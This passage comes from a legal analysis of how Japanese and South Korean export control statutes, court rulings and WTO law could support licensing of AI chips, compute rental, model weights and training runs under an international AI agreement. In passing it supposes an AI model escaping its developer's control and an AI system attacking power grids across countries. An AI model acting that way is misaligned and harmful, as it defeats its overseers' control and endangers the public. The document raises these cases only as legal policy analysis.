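| American company, contracting from the United States | Chinese company in Shanghai | Osaka | No |
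| Japanese company | Tokyo branch of the Chinese company | Osaka | No |

The last two rows show serious gaps. A Chinese company could open a Tokyo office and rent through it, and a large American cloud company could sign its foreign contracts in the United States. The finance minister's power to decide who counts as a resident would not close these gaps, because it applies only to unclear cases and these are clear. Closing them would require amending the Act or using other leverage, such as the US permission that some foreign data centres now need to obtain advanced chips.

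Where Article 25(6) applies, the cabinet could set a threshold below which no licence is needed, so METI would not have to review small contracts, such as a foreign student renting one chip for an afternoon. For larger customers, METI could require the provider, as a condition of the licence, to verify the customer's identity and report any training run above 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval.

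A foreign customer could still train a model on Japanese chips and then download the weights. The provider would need a licence to rent out the chips, but the download probably wouldn't need one, because the customer is only retrieving its own file. METI would have to address the download in the conditions of the rental licence.

South Korea's Decree lists the services that the Act covers, such as engineering, design, and planning and consulting for computer systems. It doesn't mention renting out computers, but Article 3 lets the minister add other businesses "with good potential for exportation", such as knowledge-based services. Remote computing fits that description well, although the provision was presumably meant to promote exports.

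Once the minister had added computing, the treaty clauses could apply to it if there were a binding treaty or a new ground in the Decree. South Korea doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of METI's cloud guidance, but companies there have started to worry about the question. The headline of 김's November 2026 article asks whether merely connecting to AI from abroad could be subject to export control.

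### What the American cases show

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

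The rule at least provides a model for drafting. It classified weights as technology in the computer section of the American list, and it set its threshold in training operations, which developers can estimate. METI could copy both features, and the South Korean list uses much the same categories. But nobody tested the classification in court. The threshold was also a hundred times the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty bans training altogether, so an AI agreement might need a much lower one.

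The legal basis is harder to carry over. The United States could list model weights on its own, and Japan's cabinet could try to do the same if it found a danger to peace and security, but South Korea's minister needs multilateral cooperation. If the American rule had survived and allies had copied it, the minister could have cited their shared controls. Since the rule was withdrawn, the minister would have to rely on the AI agreement itself.

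The second case was quicker and more forceful. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has, in practice, a licensing system for AI models.

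METI could try something similar by notifying a developer that it needs a licence to provide a particular model to foreign customers. Its catch-all controls already work this way, and it would need no new rule. But METI would have to treat the model as technology or a program and point to a concern about weapons. That might be possible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be harder if the concern was that the model might escape its developer's control.

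Neither Japan nor South Korea could use these statutes to order a developer to withdraw a model from domestic customers. A Japanese developer could block foreign users and keep serving everyone else. It might withdraw the model completely if it couldn't tell the two groups apart, but that would be its own choice. South Korea's rule on technology could make it harder to separate them, since it also covers foreigners living there.

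The American government also had an advantage because the developer was American. A Japanese or South Korean order would affect fewer of the world's leading models, though it could matter for foreign developers that run their models in data centres in either country.

### Reporting before signing

Japan's scheme for reporting certain technology transfers before signing, in force since December 2024, might suit AI models better than an immediate licence requirement.

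METI's advisory panel proposed the scheme in its interim report of April 2024. The panel noted that ordinary controls depend on whether a transfer poses a military risk at the time of the deal, but that a civilian partner may later become a military supplier. If that happens, METI can stop further shipments of goods, but technology already transferred can't be taken back and may spread further. The argument applies at least as well to model weights.

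To avoid burdening ordinary business, the panel narrowed the scheme in two ways. The scheme covers technologies that other countries want, cannot easily develop themselves and have good reason to seek in Japan. It also focuses on deals that let a foreign company make or develop products, such as moving production to a joint venture or outsourcing it. The panel recommended leaving out patent licences that involve no direct technical guidance. METI's *Subcommittee on Security Export Control Policy Interim Report* (2024), an English overview, adds that the scheme does not apply to exports of goods.

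The original list had ten technologies, according to Matsumoto (2024), in *Introduction Of A Prior Notification System For Overseas Technology Transfers*:

| Field | Technologies for design and manufacturing |
|---|---|
| Electronic components | Multilayer ceramic capacitors, radio filters, electrolytic copper foil, dielectric films, barium titanate powder |
| Fibres | Carbon fibre, silicon carbide fibre |
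| Semiconductors | Photoresist, non-ferrous metal target materials |
| Microscopes | Scanning and transmission electron microscopes |

The procedure has three steps:

1. The company reports the technology, the purpose of the deal and its background before signing.
2. METI and the company discuss the risks. METI can share what it knows about the foreign partner, suggest precautions and consider government support.
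3. If the discussion doesn't resolve METI's concerns, METI can require the company to apply for a licence. It decides within 30 days of the report.

If a company fails to file a report, METI normally responds with guidance and can then issue an order. In serious cases the company can face criminal penalties under Article 71 (Nakajima, Sakurada and colleagues, 2024, *Japan export control update*). The panel wanted METI to use these penalties only when necessary, so that companies would trust it enough to talk openly.

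It is hard to say how well this has worked, because METI doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received or how often it has demanded a licence. It has kept adding technologies, most recently in a package from November 2025, which suggests that it finds the scheme useful. Its Q&A from April 2025 deals with questions that would come up often with AI models, such as whether companies have to report transfers to wholly owned subsidiaries and joint research at universities.

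METI could require developers to file a report before giving a foreign company the weights of any model above a training threshold. The Act lets ministers demand reports on transactions it covers, and sending weights to a non-resident is at least a service transaction, so METI might not have to decide whether weights count as technology. It would have to decide that if it then wanted to require a licence under the catch-all controls.

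Governments could start such a scheme while still negotiating an agreement. In 2024, METI went from a draft to a working scheme in less than four months. The reports would show how often developers transfer weights abroad. But a report alone would not meet commitment 3, which requires a licence. Thirty days is also a long wait for a developer that only wants to open another data centre abroad, so METI would need to exempt transfers within the same company.

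### Training runs at home

Suppose a Japanese company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the draft treaty bans training. It uses its own chips in its own data centre in Hokkaido, and its staff are all Japanese residents with no foreign ties. Because the company exports nothing, sells no services to foreigners and shares no technology with them, it needs no licence under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

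Every licensing power in Article 25 applies only when a foreign country or a non-resident is involved, and Article 1 describes the purpose of the whole Act in terms of international transactions. Even the emergency power in Article 9, which lets a minister suspend transactions after a sudden change in the world economy, covers only transactions and actions already subject to the Act. South Korea's Decree defines exports and imports in nine ways, and each involves a foreign country, a foreigner or a non-resident.

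A treaty would not change this, because the treaty clauses give ministers a reason to restrict international trade but don't extend the statutes to domestic activity.

Many training runs have a foreign element that ministers could use to regulate them. For example, the company might rent some of its computing power abroad. In Japan, Article 25(6) covers services between residents and non-residents without specifying who provides them, so the cabinet could require permission to buy computing from a foreign provider. It could also require permission for the payment under Article 16. South Korea's Decree counts services from a non-resident as imports, so the minister could restrict them similarly.

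Japan could therefore stop its companies from evading a training limit by going abroad, but couldn't impose the limit at home. It could also use the conditions of a rental licence to restrict what foreign customers train in Japanese data centres, but not what Japanese customers train there.

The government might try to close the gap through imported chips. If the cabinet required import approval to carry out an AI treaty, METI could approve a shipment on condition that the buyer didn't use the chips for a prohibited training run. METI could argue that the condition was necessary because the treaty prohibits such runs. However, the condition would not cover chips already in Japan, and the civil fine for breaking it would be tiny compared with the cost of a large training run. A court might also doubt that a condition governing years of domestic research was the minimum necessary to control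 an import.

Inspections have the same limit. METI officials could use Article 68 to visit a data centre that had imported chips and check its records. They couldn't enter one merely because it was training a large model, and they couldn't stop a training run during a visit. Neither statute gives powers to the foreign inspectors the draft treaty requires.

Japan and South Korea therefore each need another statute to implement Commitment 6. Each statute would have to authorise ministers to limit training, inspect data centres and admit foreign inspectors, but could leave the thresholds to ministerial rules, as both export control laws do.

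## What limits do courts, constitutions and trade law set?

Courts in Japan and South Korea let ministers write control lists, but each entry has to stay within the aim and wording of the statute that authorizes it. An AI chip threshold should meet this test easily. Controls that pursue broad AI safety aims are more vulnerable to legal challenge, as are entries that exporters can't interpret with confidence. World Trade Organization (WTO) law prohibits most export restrictions, but its security exception is wide and its enforcement is weak.

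### How far a legislature may delegate

Article 41 of Japan's constitution makes the Diet the state's only law-making body. Article 73(6) lets the cabinet issue orders to carry out statutes, but an order can include penalties only if a statute authorises them. In practice, the Diet can leave the details of a crime to ministers if the statute fixes the penalty and gives them some guidance on what to prohibit.

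Japan's Supreme Court has not required statutes to give much guidance when they delegate rulemaking. In 1974 it convicted a postal worker for putting up election posters, although the statute left it to a government agency to define which political acts were crimes. Four judges dissented on this point. The court is stricter when ministers exceed the powers the Diet delegated to them. In 2013 it refused to apply a health ministry ordinance that banned online sales of many non-prescription medicines, because the statute didn't clearly authorise such a restriction on business.

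An AI chip entry would probably pass both tests. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act sets the penalty and requires a link to international peace and security. The cabinet's table in Japanese Law Translation's *Export Trade Control Order* (1949) names the type of goods, and METI adds only a number, such as a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000. If METI used the integrated circuits heading to control ordinary phone chips, the entry would be easier to challenge because those chips have so little connection to peace and security.

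South Korea's constitution has more detailed rules. Article 75 lets the president issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates "specifically", so an open-ended delegation is invalid. Article 95 lets ministers issue ordinances under a statute or decree. Article 37(2) allows restrictions on rights only by statute, and only where necessary for national security, public order or public welfare.

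South Korea's control list is in a public notice, a type of rule that none of these articles mentions, but the courts have accepted such notices. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that an administrative rule can bind the public if a statute delegates the matter to it and the rule completes the statute. A rule that exceeds the delegation does not bind the public. The Constitutional Court agreed in 2004 that a statute can delegate to a notice, but only for technical or minor matters where delegation is unavoidable. Dissenting judges thought that the constitution's list of legal instruments was complete and therefore excluded notices.

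For crimes, the Constitutional Court also requires a statute to make clear roughly what conduct is punishable and to set the maximum penalty. A TPP threshold meets these conditions fairly well because it is technical, it changes with the hardware, and exporters know from the Foreign Trade Act that they need permits for listed goods. Controls on model weights are riskier. The Decree lets the minister designate new kinds of digital data, but whether to control AI models at all looks like a policy choice that the Assembly, or at least the president, should make. A decree that named AI models and left only the threshold to the minister would be safer.

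### The exhibition that went to court

In 1969, the Tokyo District Court reasoned that Cold War export restrictions exceeded a statute limited to economic aims, but the exporter lost the case.

According to the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the organiser of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied in November 1968 to export about 1,000 exhibits. In January 1969 the trade ministry, METI's predecessor, refused 19 of them, mostly electronics, because of restrictions agreed in CoCom. The organiser sued for 1 million yen, arguing that the refusal had damaged its reputation and led China to cancel the Shanghai half of the exhibition.

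The ministry had no security power to rely on. The *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Law* (1949), as the Act was then called, allowed only restrictions needed for the balance of payments and the sound development of trade or the economy. The government therefore argued that refusing the exhibits was good for the Japanese economy, because the United States and others might cut off technology, loans and export markets if Japan did not follow CoCom's controls.

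The court rejected this. It held that the constitution protects the freedom to export as part of the freedom to do business, so the ministry could refuse approval only for purely and directly economic reasons, such as balancing supply and demand, and not for political reasons with indirect economic benefits. The court left the government to decide whether Japan should follow CoCom. But since CoCom's agreements weren't treaties, Japan could enforce them only through a domestic law that suited their purpose.

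The refusal was therefore unlawful. But the organiser could get damages only if the minister had been at fault, and the court found no fault because the law was unsettled and many officials shared the ministry's reading. It dismissed the claim and ordered the organiser to pay the costs. Having won, the government had nothing to appeal.

The ministry carried on as before and exporters rarely objected, according to the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that described Japan's export controls a few years after the Toshiba Machine affair. (Nomos puts the number of exhibits at nearly 3,000, but the judgment is the better source.) In a later case, the Supreme Court of Japan (1975) declined to decide whether controls based on CoCom's list were constitutional, because the unapproved exports had nothing to do with the list.

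### How peace and security entered the Act

The Diet first responded in 1980 with amendments that added "security clauses" to the articles on capital transactions and services, according to *International Law*, a commentary in the Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law. The article on exports of goods seems to have kept its economic wording.

The Toshiba Machine case could have tested that wording. The sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union came to light too late for prosecutors to charge the company over the machines themselves. They instead charged it over twelve replacement cutter heads, exported in June 1984, and over software that another company's employee had carried abroad in a handbag. The court convicted without examining whether the Act allowed controls based on CoCom. According to one explanation reported in the commentary, the defence avoided the question so as not to anger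 the Americans.

In 1987 the Diet closed the gap by writing the maintenance of international peace and security into Article 48, on goods, and Article 25, on technology. According to the Nomos Corporation, the Diet also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. Article 1 now includes peace and security among the purposes of the whole Act, which it did not do in 1949.

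The 1969 judgment therefore no longer prevents Japan from enforcing an informal agreement about strategic goods. But its approach could still matter for AI. The court decided for itself what kind of reason the Act allowed, and was willing to leave the minister discretion only within that limit.

### Does AI safety count as peace and security?

METI usually describes the aim of its controls in military terms. In its summary of the 2025 list changes, for example, it says their purpose is to prevent the military use of important and emerging technologies. An AI agreement meant to keep AI out of weapons programmes, or to stop terrorists from using it to make pathogens, clearly fits that aim.

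An agreement about loss of control over AI is a harder case. The argument in favour is that an AI system that attacked power grids in several countries would endanger international security even if no government intended it. The UN Security Council took a similarly broad view in 2014, when it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

However, the Diet added these words in response to exports of machine tools that the United States linked to quieter Soviet submarines, and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. A Japanese court would probably still accept loss of control over AI as a reason for export controls if the cabinet could point to serious evidence. Protecting jobs or copyright would be much harder to justify under the Act.

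The question may never come up for hardware, because the chips that could train a dangerous civilian model also have military uses, and METI could justify listing them on those grounds alone. It would matter more if METI refused a licence to an honest civilian buyer only because of the size of the planned training run, or if the cabinet listed model weights with no obvious military use.

A binding treaty would mostly avoid the problem, because the treaty clause in Article 48(3) does not require a finding that the goods threaten peace. The Diet would also have approved the treaty, which would answer the 1969 court's objection that CoCom had no basis in law.

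To implement a political agreement, the government would have to rely on the clause's wording on peace efforts, so it would again have to show that AI safety concerns peace. Article 48(3) also allows restrictions for the sound development of trade and the economy, but the court read similar wording narrowly in 1969. Ministers who argued that Japan had to follow an AI agreement to avoid possible US retaliation would be repeating the argument that failed in that case.

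### The spray dryer case

The most important recent case on Japan's control list concerns a single word. Ohkawara Kakohki, a company in Yokohama, makes spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder. Such machines can dry milk or medicines, but they can also dry bacteria for use in biological weapons. Under the ordinance at the time, a dryer needed an export licence if it met three conditions, according to CISTEC:

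- It evaporated between 0.4 and 400 kilograms of water per hour.
- It could produce particles averaging 10 micrometres or less, or could do so after a minimal change of parts.
- Its interior could undergo *mekkin* (sterilisation) or *sakkin* without anyone moving the machine.

*Sakkin* (殺菌) literally means killing bacteria, but no export control rule defined it clearly. Tokyo's police held that a dryer qualified if its own heat could kill even one kind of dangerous microbe when it was run empty. The company argued that *sakkin* meant using chemicals. It relied on text that Japan had adopted in 2013 from the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons.

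The police arrested the company's president, Masaaki Okawara, and two colleagues in March 2020, after a three-year investigation. Two of the three spent almost a year in detention. The third, the adviser Shizuo Aishima, developed stomach cancer while detained and died in February 2021. On 30 July 2021, just before the first hearing, prosecutors dropped the charges because they doubted that the dryers were on the list, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese export compliance company.

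The company, the two surviving men and Aishima's family sued. On 27 December 2023, the Tokyo District Court ordered the Japanese and Tokyo governments to pay about 160 million yen, according to The Japan Times (2023). The Tokyo High Court raised the total to about 166 million yen on 28 May 2025, according to The Nation's *High Court orders Japan, Tokyo Govts to compensate over probe* (2025). The company's share was about 151 million yen, according to the High Court. Neither government appealed, so the judgment became final on 11 June.

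The High Court agreed with the company about the meaning of *sakkin*. It reasoned that Japan had listed spray dryers only to implement the Australia Group's agreement, so the word had to mean what the agreement meant, which was the use of chemicals to destroy the infectivity of microbes in general. If the government wanted to control more than the agreement did, it had to say so in the ordinance.

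The court also made three general points about METI's rules:

- METI's reading of an ordinance deserves attention, but the courts have the final word.
- A circular is an internal instruction and cannot add to what exporters must do.
- If a criminal rule is unclear, courts should read it narrowly.

The court seemed to go further when it wrote that an ordinance, unlike a statute, cannot in principle add new restrictions on people's rights. It probably meant that METI can't go beyond what the Act and the Cabinet Order authorise, since it never questioned the listing of spray dryers itself. Taken literally, the remark would threaten most of METI's list, including the chipmaking equipment METI added in 2023.

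The government had to pay because investigators had done more than misread an unclear rule. The High Court thought that the misreading alone might not have made the arrests unlawful. But METI officials had warned the police that the definition was unclear and that Japan shouldn't be much stricter than other countries. Employees had also told investigators that one part of the dryer stayed too cool to kill bacteria, and the police didn't test it.

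### Writing a list that exporters can follow

METI replaced *sakkin* with *shōdoku* (disinfection) in November 2025 and limited it to chemical methods, according to CISTEC. The unclear word had been in the entry for twelve years. Officials did not have to work on that entry as fast as an AI agreement might require, so a technical annex written into law within weeks could easily contain worse problems. METI has already had to correct its list of AI chips, changing an example and the way exporters calculate TPP.

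The case suggests two precautions for an AI list. First, the international text should be published. The High Court could settle the meaning of *sakkin* because it could read what the Australia Group had agreed. The unpublished three-country understanding of 2023 would have given it less guidance. Second, METI should state in the ordinance where it intends to be stricter than the agreement.

Controls are also safer when they depend on properties that exporters can measure. CISTEC's industry committee complained that the spray dryer entry depended on what a machine was "capable of". To show that a dryer was exempt, its maker might have had to test it on more than 100 microbes, including anthrax and plague, which a maker of civilian machines can't do safely or legally. An AI entry for "models capable of helping to design a pathogen" would create the same difficulty, because a developer would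 need to run dangerous tests to find out whether it needed a licence and could never prove that no user would find a way to get the information.

TPP is much better in this respect, because an exporter can calculate it from a data sheet. A threshold in training operations is in between. Suppose a company takes a published model that used 9 × 10²³ operations and trains it further with 2 × 10²³. The total exceeds 10²⁴, but the company's own work doesn't. An entry with a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to specify whether it applies to the total or only to the company's own training.

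The best reply to these worries is that no list is perfectly clear, and official guidance can deal with most doubtful cases. South Korean exporters can ask for an official classification before they ship. According to the Nomos Corporation, Japan's trade ministry issued certificates in the 1980s, valid for three years, confirming that a product was outside CoCom's controls. After the Ohkawara judgment, Japan's police and prosecutors promised to work more closely with METI on interpreting the rules.

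A company that disclosed all the facts and received a written ruling that its chip needed no licence would be hard to convict. But the ruling has to be in writing and available to the exporter. METI officials' doubts about the police theory didn't help Ohkawara Kakohki at the time, because they expressed them in private meetings with the police. For an AI agreement, METI could publish worked examples alongside the draft rule and answer questions during the two months before it took effect, but it can't use a circular to widen a control-list entry that is too narrow.

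CISTEC's committee proposed a sensible compromise of keeping the list specific and using catch-all controls for new products until the government can list them. METI could use those controls if a manufacturer designed an AI chip to fall just below the threshold, but it would need some evidence about the particular shipment. Tagami and Morimoto argue, in an outline for a talk on the Act, that the government bears the burden of proof when it tells an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, and that a bare possibility of diversion isn't enough.

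### South Korean courts and strategic items

Recent South Korean rulings mostly concern punishment. In its May 2026 review, the law firm Yulchon worried that courts' frequent use of fines and suspended sentences might not deter exporters, while the United States and Japan were strengthening criminal enforcement and the confiscation of profits. Light sentences could also weaken an AI agreement, because the profit from one illegal shipment of chips may be far larger than the fine.

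No prominent South Korean ruling appears to have struck an item off the control list or decided what counts as "comparable" international cooperation under the 2024 amendment. Exporters have had little reason to bring such a case, because most items on the list came from regimes that South Korea had long belonged to. A permit requirement for high-bandwidth memory might give them a reason. Samsung and SK hynix could afford a long constitutional dispute, but they would hesitate to sue the ministry that decides on their permits.

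### The minimum necessary

Article 47's requirement to keep export restrictions to a minimum dates from 1949, while the "minimum necessary" wording in Article 1 is newer. The original Article 2 also required the government to review its controls with the aim of gradually removing them, but the Diet has since deleted that article.

The court held in 1969 that Article 47 gave effect to a constitutional freedom, so ministers had to respect it whenever they interpreted the Act. For an AI agreement, this favours requiring licences rather than banning exports, setting the threshold no lower than the agreement needs, and offering simple bulk licences for destinations with little risk of diversion.

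The principle also favours revising the threshold as technology improves. METI could exempt small sales of gaming cards that now exceed the threshold, or keep controlling them on the grounds that smugglers would otherwise buy thousands one at a time. A court would probably accept either choice if METI explained it, because judges are reluctant to second-guess technical judgments about security. The principle is more likely to matter when officials draft a rule than after a company sues.

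South Korea's Constitutional Court applies a similar test under Article 37(2) of the constitution. It asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, is no harsher than necessary, and does more good than harm. A permit requirement for large shipments of advanced chips should pass. A complete export ban on memory also used in ordinary servers would be much harder to defend, particularly if permits could achieve nearly as much.

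### WTO law

Japan, South Korea, China and the United States all belong to the WTO. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, prohibits members from restricting exports, including through licences, except by duties, taxes and charges. Article I requires members to treat each other equally. An AI agreement that approved chip exports to its parties and refused them to everyone else would, at first sight, violate both.

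Governments normally defend export controls under the security exception in GATT Article XXI. It lets a WTO member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, including trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The exception also covers action taken under UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution on AI would give controls that implement it a very strong defence.

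The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view. In a 2019 dispute over Russian restrictions on transit, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it. Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

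Controls on chips with clear military uses should therefore be fairly safe. Controls meant only to prevent an accident with civilian AI would be less safe, since a panel might not regard the general risk from AI as an emergency in international relations. Governments could also use Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life. But it doesn't let them discriminate without a good reason, so they would have to show that buyers in non-party states posed a greater danger.

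A ruling in the dispute between Japan and South Korea might have clarified how these rules apply to export licensing, but the WTO panel never issued one. South Korea complained in September 2019 about Japan's tighter controls on three chip materials, and the WTO agreed to set up the panel in July 2020. South Korea withdrew the complaint after Japan eased the controls in March 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily. A complaint can therefore remain open for more than three years while the controls continue.

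Even a ruling might have settled little, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and a government that loses can often block the result by appealing "into the void". Nakatomi (2024), in *Security Exceptions and WTO Reform*, considers such appeals likely in security disputes and suggests a binding procedure with only one stage. He also raises the possibility of compensating countries harmed by security measures without finding a breach of the rules.

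Japan has less freedom than the United States to escape a WTO defeat by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. In 2023 it joined an interim arrangement whose members, including China, take their appeals to arbitrators instead. If China stayed outside an AI agreement and successfully challenged Japanese chip controls, Japan could appeal only to those arbitrators.

The parties to an AI agreement could promise not to bring WTO complaints against each other over its controls, but the promise would not bind other WTO members. The parties could also ask for a waiver like the one WTO members granted in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, which restricts the diamond trade with countries outside it. But the WTO almost always decides by consensus, so a country that objected to being cut off from AI chips could probably block a waiver.
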